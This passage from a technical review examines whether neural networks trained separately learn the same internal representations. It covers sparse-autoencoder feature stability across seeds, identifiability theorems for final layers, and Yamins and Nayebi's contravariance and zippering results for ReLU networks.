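| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | 8 times the layer's width | 1.1–3.9% |

Dictionary size explains part of the range, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries for the same model agreed less and that longer training increased agreement. Shorter training may help explain the last row, because Borobia and colleagues used activations from 1.5 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Pythia.

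Borobia and colleagues also matched features between each original model and its pruned copies. With light pruning, typically 50 to 80 percent of the features matched. The rate was much lower between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. The researchers treated that lower rate as a noise floor and concluded that their comparison measured real effects of pruning. But a pruned copy can't resemble the original more closely than the original resembles itself. They apparently used the same SAE seed for the original and the copy, so both dictionaries would have started from the same directions. The high match rate may therefore largely reflect the shared seed.

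Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Its developers told them that every SAE started from the same seed, which could have inflated the matches another team found between neighbouring layers. Lan and colleagues also used Gemma Scope, but the shared seed probably affected their results less. They paired features by activation, and their two main models have layers of different widths.

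### Unstable features in recurring subspaces

For each feature in one SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues counted how many of 95 other SAEs contained a similar direction. About 52 percent of features were "stable", meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs. About 10 percent were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5 percent.

Stable features carried most of the useful signal. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of either stable or unstable features from the SAE's reconstruction, taking out four times as many unstable ones, and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing the stable features did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features were active less often, 0.18 percent of the time on average compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, but removing four times as many more than made up for that difference.

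Stable and unstable features also responded to different things. A language model wrote a short description of each feature. Among the descriptions that worked well, 39 percent of those for unstable features contained the word "substring", compared with 11 percent of those for stable features. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "Tro", while a typical stable one responded to the phrase "no longer" and similar expressions.

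The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. A classifier trained on one run to recognize unstable features from their directions worked almost as well on other runs. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also described other runs' unstable features well. This region is large enough that some overlap between runs would occur by chance. Its effective dimension is about 60 percent of the layer's width, compared with 80 percent for stable features.

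To test a possible cause, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Twenty of the directions lay in a single plane, and the other eighty had no such restriction. SAEs recovered the eighty in nearly every run, but features for the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the points in one plane, so each run may learn a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

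Li and colleagues found this pattern of shared subspaces and unshared axes among neurons, but here it appears within a single network. Both SAEs receive exactly the same activations, so the difference between them can't come from the network. If two networks' features span the same subspace along different directions, that difference may come from the SAEs, and the networks themselves may not differ there.

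### Consequences for comparing networks

Suppose two networks had exactly the same features, and researchers trained a separate SAE on each. If the SAEs were as inconsistent as those for Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the SAEs' features would match. So a 30 percent match would not be evidence that two networks had learned different features. A high match is more informative, provided that the SAEs didn't share a seed and that joint training didn't create the agreement.

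Agreement between SAEs trained on two networks should therefore be compared with agreement between SAEs trained on one network from different seeds, measured by the same rule. Lan and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-70m and found an average SVCCA of 0.376, well below the 0.70 they found between two different Gemma models. They attribute the low score to insufficient training of the Pythia SAEs, so each set of SAEs needs its own baseline.

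More training alone may not eliminate unstable features. In GPT-2, their share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. SAEs that use a ReLU and a sparsity penalty instead of TopK were much more consistent, with 81 percent stable features and only 0.3 percent unstable ones. However, they explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for TopK.

Comparing only features that recur across several SAEs for each network may work better. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that had recurred most often. After brief tuning, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features almost disappeared, but many of the remaining features received plausible descriptions. Recurrence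 across seeds is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned than a plausible description is.

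## Does computing the same function force networks to share a representation?

Theorems can establish what two networks must have in common if they compute exactly the same function, whereas experiments measure how similar trained networks are in practice. What the networks must share depends on the kind of network, the layer, and whether the network has more neurons than it needs to compute the function.

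### Linear networks with equal functions

As shown earlier, a linear network that computes W₂W₁x keeps the same function if GW₁ replaces W₁ and W₂G⁻¹ replaces W₂, for any invertible matrix G. This replacement can change the lengths of the hidden activations and the angles between them. If two inputs have hidden activations h and h′, their inner product hᵀh′ becomes (Gh)ᵀ(Gh′) = hᵀGᵀGh′. This equals hᵀh′ for every h and h′ only if GᵀG = I, which makes G a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

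Suppose the hidden activations for a cat and a dog are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart. Multiplying them by the matrix G with rows (1, 9) and (0, 1) gives (1, 0) and (9, 1), which are about 6 degrees apart. The new second layer starts by subtracting nine times the second neuron's activation from the first's, which restores the old values, so the outputs stay the same.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe worked out every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error when the hidden layer is not a bottleneck. Multiplying by G does not produce all of them, because inputs often vary in ways that don't matter for the task, and the hidden layer can carry this variation as long as the second layer gives it zero weight or cancels it out. The hidden activations can therefore have almost any geometry. In one demonstration,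 Braun and colleagues chose weights that correctly placed items in a hierarchy of categories while the items' hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant.

They divided the solutions into four classes. In the table, X holds the training inputs, one per column, so W₁X holds the hidden activations.

| Class | Requirement besides lowest training error | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | None | Almost arbitrary |
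| Least-squares | Smallest ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Smallest ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

A network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output shows why small weights determine the hidden layer's geometry. If the two weights must multiply to 4, weights of 1 and 4 have squares that add up to 17, while 2 and 2 give the minimum, 8. In a larger network, the same balance applies to each direction of the overall map and determines how much the hidden layer stretches that direction. The hidden layer can then vary only by a rotation, which changes none of the norms in the table.

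Two networks in the same minimum-norm class therefore compute the same function with the same geometry, each in an arbitrary basis. The two minimum-norm classes generally have different geometries, but the geometries coincide if, for example, the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

### Pressures that narrow the choice

Why would a network end up in one of the classes with a fixed geometry? Braun and colleagues considered three possible pressures.

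Two-layer linear networks can generalize equally well with different representations, because their error on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁ and not on how it is split between the layers. Robustness to noisy inputs also depends only on the product. Input noise with variance σ² adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss, which favours least-squares solutions but leaves their hidden geometry almost arbitrary.

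Noise in the weights has a different effect. An error in W₂ is multiplied by the hidden activations, and an error in W₁ is multiplied by W₂, so the noise raises the loss less when the activations and W₂ are small. With suitably scaled noise, the part of the expected loss that depends on the choice of solution is proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², which only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimize.

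On this account, networks share a geometry because something favours small weights or activations, not because they compute the same function. Ordinary training often does this. Weight decay penalizes ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² directly, and gradient descent may tend toward small-norm solutions even without it. This could explain why trained networks have more similar geometries than their functions require, but the theorems describe only the solutions, not how training reaches them.

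Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images, displayed together, looked like a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same. Ordinary training would never produce such a network, so this result shows only how little the labels constrain the hidden layer.

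### ReLU networks with neurons to spare

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended this work to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They studied a broad set of weight changes that preserve the function exactly, and proved that all of them act on the hidden layer by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons' activation patterns, or by reversing these steps.

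They then asked how similar the hidden geometry could be to an arbitrary reference, such as a brain recording, without changing the function. They measured similarity as the correlation between the two sets of inner products. The range of possible scores grows with the width of the layer, up to a limit that is the same for every function. If there is at most one more test input than there are input dimensions, as can easily happen with images, the range typically runs from almost −1 to almost 1, so a network could get nearly any similarity score regardless of the function it computes.

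This extreme result may need a very wide layer. The proof guarantees the full range once the layer has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more neurons than the function needs, where P is the number of test inputs. That is 44 extra neurons for 10 inputs but almost half a million for 1,000. Narrower layers might also reach the full range, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons cannot remove the last neuron that switches at a fold in a ReLU network's function. Two networks related by these changes must therefore both have a neuron for every fold, although the neurons may switch on in opposite directions. The function thus fixes some of the axes and leaves the geometry almost free, which is nearly the reverse of the idea that networks share a geometry and differ in their axes.

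Requiring small weights again removes most of the freedom in choosing a representation. Theiss and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, all ReLU networks that compute the same function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights have the same geometry, however wide the layer is. Each neuron's pattern counts toward this geometry in proportion to the neuron's contribution to the function. Unlike in the linear case, the representation cannot be freely rotated, and the neurons are also the same, except that one neuron may be split into several copies.

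The discussion so far concerns networks that compute exactly the same function, but networks can solve the same task without meeting that condition. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on exclusive-or, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Training from random weights, with no construction by hand, produced six solutions that fell into two families. Both families solve the task, but they compute different functions, and the hidden geometries of networks from opposite families were almost uncorrelated.

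### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that produce the same outputs in very different ways. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture. The picture shows the network's whole behaviour on the grid, and one can draw each hidden neuron's activations in the same way.

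Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks through an open-ended search, produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by stochastic gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks' outputs matched, but their hidden neurons looked radically different.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each concept has a single mechanism that doesn't interfere with the others. The evolved network came close to this ideal. When they varied the weights, the changes isolated single underlying concepts much better in networks nearer the ideal.

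This case is only limited evidence about networks trained from different seeds, because the two networks came from different search procedures. Kumar and colleagues call it a toy domain. Their pictures of neurons and their changes to weights also depend on the choice of axes, so both could look different even if the layers had the same geometry. The skull example shows that very different neurons can produce the same output, but it doesn't show how much the geometry differs.

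### What equal outputs fix in the last layer

Some theorems, however, show that networks with equal outputs must share some internal properties. Statisticians call a model identifiable if its outputs determine its internal quantities, possibly up to a stated transformation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result of this kind for networks with the type of final layer used in most classifiers and language models. The last hidden layer turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x). Each possible answer y also has a list of M numbers, g(y), and the network gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot is the inner product.

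Suppose a second network, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input:

1. For any two answers y₁ and y₂, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both networks. In this ratio, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels.
2. Taking logarithms gives f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)) = f′(x)·(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)).
3. Choose M pairs of answers and put the differences into the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
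4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). The same invertible linear map therefore connects the two last layers for every input.

The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 easily meets this condition because it has about 50,000 possible tokens, while the last layer of its smallest version has 768 numbers. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 64 neurons in its last hidden layer does not, because ten classes give only nine independent differences. Equal outputs would then fix nine combinations of neurons and leave the rest of the layer free. Kornblith and colleagues found that two copies of such a classifier shared about ten directions in that layer, close to the minimum that equal outputs would require.

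The theorem does not guarantee a shared geometry, since an invertible linear map can change distances. It also covers only the last hidden layer. Roeder and colleagues compared four GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences and found that their last layers were more linearly related than three earlier ones. That fits the theorem, although the models' outputs were not equal. In another experiment, they trained networks to match patches of CIFAR-10 images. Linear similarity rose with the amount of data and as the number of hidden units increased from 64 to 8,192. They always compared 64-dimensional representations, so a bias toward wide layers can't explain the increase.

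### When outputs are only nearly equal

The proof requires the outputs to be exactly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two networks can have almost identical outputs even when no linear map even approximately relates their last layers.

Two networks can each arrange their classes around a circle and place every image near its own class, but put the classes in different orders. If the vectors g(y) are long, both networks assign almost all the probability to the same class, so their outputs nearly agree. Yet no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. In a simulation of this kind, Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the vectors from 3 to 18, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the two representations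 never rose above 0.001.

This is possible because the divergence weights each answer by its probability, so very unlikely answers barely affect it. But the proof for equal outputs uses the ratios between the probabilities of all the answers, including the unlikely ones. This difference also allows modular addition networks with different frequencies to agree on every answer although their logits are uncorrelated.

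Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions in the last layer. In one run, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation was only 0.55. The divergence between the two networks' outputs was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well without producing nearly equal outputs. A two-dimensional layer also makes different arrangements more likely, because the ten classes have to line up around a circle.

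One way to close the gap is to compare the logarithms of all the probabilities, so that unlikely answers count too. Nielsen and colleagues defined such a distance and proved that if it is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the last layers is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the layer. The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.00065 for a layer with 768 dimensions. Their CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to be useful. On small artificial tasks, wider networks had smaller distances between them and more similar representations.

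### Why a linear map can't remove a kink

Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem. *Contravariance Theory*, an August 2026 preprint by Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi, addresses it. The paper builds on the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Yamins proposed informally in 2024 and which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions for a network of a given size, so any two solutions should be more alike.

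Yamins and Nayebi compare the values that enter the ReLUs of two networks, A and B. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift turns A's values into B's without losing information. They are strongly aligned if each neuron's value in one is a multiple of a neuron's value in the other. A neuron is used if its value crosses zero somewhere on the task's inputs and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. Their main theorem is that if A and B are exactly weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, each used neuron in the earlier layer of A has its own partner in B, a neuron whose value is a multiple of its value.

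For example, suppose A's layer has the values a and b, and B's layer has the same values rotated by 45 degrees, (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. If b stays at 3 while a rises from −1 to 1, ReLU(a) in A is zero until a reaches 0 and then rises, so the next layer's values have a kink there. In B, the first value stays negative and the second stays positive, so neither ReLU switches and the next layer's values move along a straight line. No linear map can turn a straight line into a bent one, or straighten a bent one without losing information, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned.

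The general argument has four steps:

1. When a used neuron in A crosses zero, the values in A's next layer change slope.
2. The map between the next layers loses no information, so B's next layer must change slope at the same point.
3. B's values before the ReLU are a linear map of A's, which has no kinks. The change of slope must therefore come from a neuron in B that crosses zero at that point.
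4. This holds along the whole boundary where A's neuron is zero. Two linear functions that are zero on the same boundary are multiples of each other, so B's neuron is a multiple of A's.

Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar result for softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, using curvature in place of kinks.

The theorem covers only used neurons. To express how much a task demands of a layer, Yamins and Nayebi define m as the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of that architecture can reach a given loss. If A reaches that loss and its layer has d neurons, then

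share of A's neurons with an exact partner ≥ m/d

For example, if every solution uses at least 128 neurons and A's layer has 512, at least a quarter of A's neurons have partners.

This rules out unrelated bases for the used neurons, but the two networks can still have different geometries. Matched neurons can differ in scale and in number of copies between the networks, and both affect the distances between inputs.

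### Working back from the output

The theorem assumes that two adjacent layers are already weakly aligned. For minimal networks, in which no neuron within a layer is redundant, Yamins and Nayebi assume weak alignment only at the last layer being compared. The layer before it is then strongly aligned, and so is the one before that, and so on back through the network. They call this zippering.

The main obstacle is that several nontrivial layers can together leave their input unchanged. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so a pair of opposite neurons can pass a number along as is. Inserting such steps at different depths in two networks would not affect their outputs. Yamins and Nayebi proved that minimality rules out most of these cases and that the rest require very special weights. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of meeting that requirement.

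They also proved a version that allows for a small mismatch e at the last layer. If the mismatch can grow by a factor of at most Lᵢ at each step back, then

share of neurons that match closely ≥ 1 − e²(L₁L₂…)² / ((1 − θ)²d)

where θ sets how close a match has to be, with 1 meaning exact. The bound can weaken quickly with depth. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, θ is 0.9 and the mismatch can double at each step. To guarantee that half the neurons match, e must be at most 0.05 for a layer five steps back, but about 0.0016 for one ten steps back.

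Transformers are a partial exception. The argument applies to the MLP neurons and to the attention heads, up to a change of basis within each head. But no kinks fix the axes of the residual stream, so those axes can differ between networks, although linear agreement can still pass back through the stream. In the merging experiments of Theus and colleagues, the stream had to be rotated but the neurons inside the blocks only had to be reordered, which fits this pattern.

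### Do trained networks meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little on hard tasks, because even good performance ends up forcing neurons to match. The theorems do not quite support this. Zippering starts from linear agreement at the last layer, which good performance does not guarantee, as the modular addition networks show. A harder task may leave less room for such differences, but separately trained ImageNet classifiers still disagree on 16 percent of images.

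Nor do trained networks ever agree exactly. For that case, Yamins and Nayebi give a softer version of the main theorem, which counts only neurons that match closely:

share of A's neurons that match closely ≥ m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the errors of the linear maps at the two layers, and W is B's weight matrix between them. The constant κ is positive and depends on the set of networks considered and on how close a match has to be. Yamins and Nayebi proved that κ exists but haven't calculated it for any real architecture, so nobody can yet tell how small the errors must be for the bound to guarantee anything.

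The ratio m/d is also unknown. Yamins and Nayebi expect it to be moderate or high in real networks. They point out that layers are narrow compared with the variety of things a network has to recognize, and that larger language models keep getting better, which suggests that the extra neurons are useful. But a neuron can improve a network slightly without being necessary to reach a given loss. The wide networks that Ito and colleagues trained with strong weight decay used only a small part of each layer. Researchers could measure the ratio by pruning a layer, or retraining the network with a narrower one, to see how many neurons the layer can do without.

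Redundant neurons are a problem for zippering in particular. Theiss and colleagues object that the contravariance principle need not hold for networks with more neurons than they need. Developers build larger models for harder tasks, so the set of solutions may not shrink as tasks get harder. The two papers disagree more about geometry than about neurons. Both allow extra neurons, copies and changes of scale, and in both, the neurons a function needs recur. They differ mainly on how much of a real network these neurons make up.

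Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks are minimal and whether training avoids the special weights for which zippering fails. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being among these, but trained weights aren't drawn that way. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should tend to produce the special weights. They also cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics across seeds, although their weights differed more. This supports the general principle, but similar dynamics don't require matching neurons.

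The available data on neurons are hard to reconcile with both a high m/d and close linear agreement. If half of a layer's neurons were necessary and the linear maps fitted well enough, about half the neurons should have close partners. In the fourth convolutional layer of Li and colleagues' classifiers, 92 percent had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The theorem can still be correct, but only if at least one of its conditions fails badly in that layer. Poor linear agreement is a likely candidate because the linear maps Li and colleagues fitted there predicted very little, though the fitting itself may have failed.

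Imran Thobani and colleagues found that AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds match better under a linear map before each nonlinearity than after it. Yamins and Nayebi take the drop as a sign that the networks use their nonlinearities. The drop is also evidence that many neurons have no counterpart in the other network, because if every neuron had a partner that differed only by a positive scale, the ReLU outputs would match as well as the inputs do. Some pairs might match with opposite signs, which would also lower the agreement after the ReLU, but comparing individual neurons could detect that.

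The prediction for transformers is easier to test because it is specific about where neurons should match, which is in the MLP. But only a small minority of GPT-2's MLP neurons recur across seeds, which is a problem for the prediction. Either GPT-2 needs few of its MLP neurons individually, or models from different seeds are too far from linear agreement for the theorem to constrain them much.
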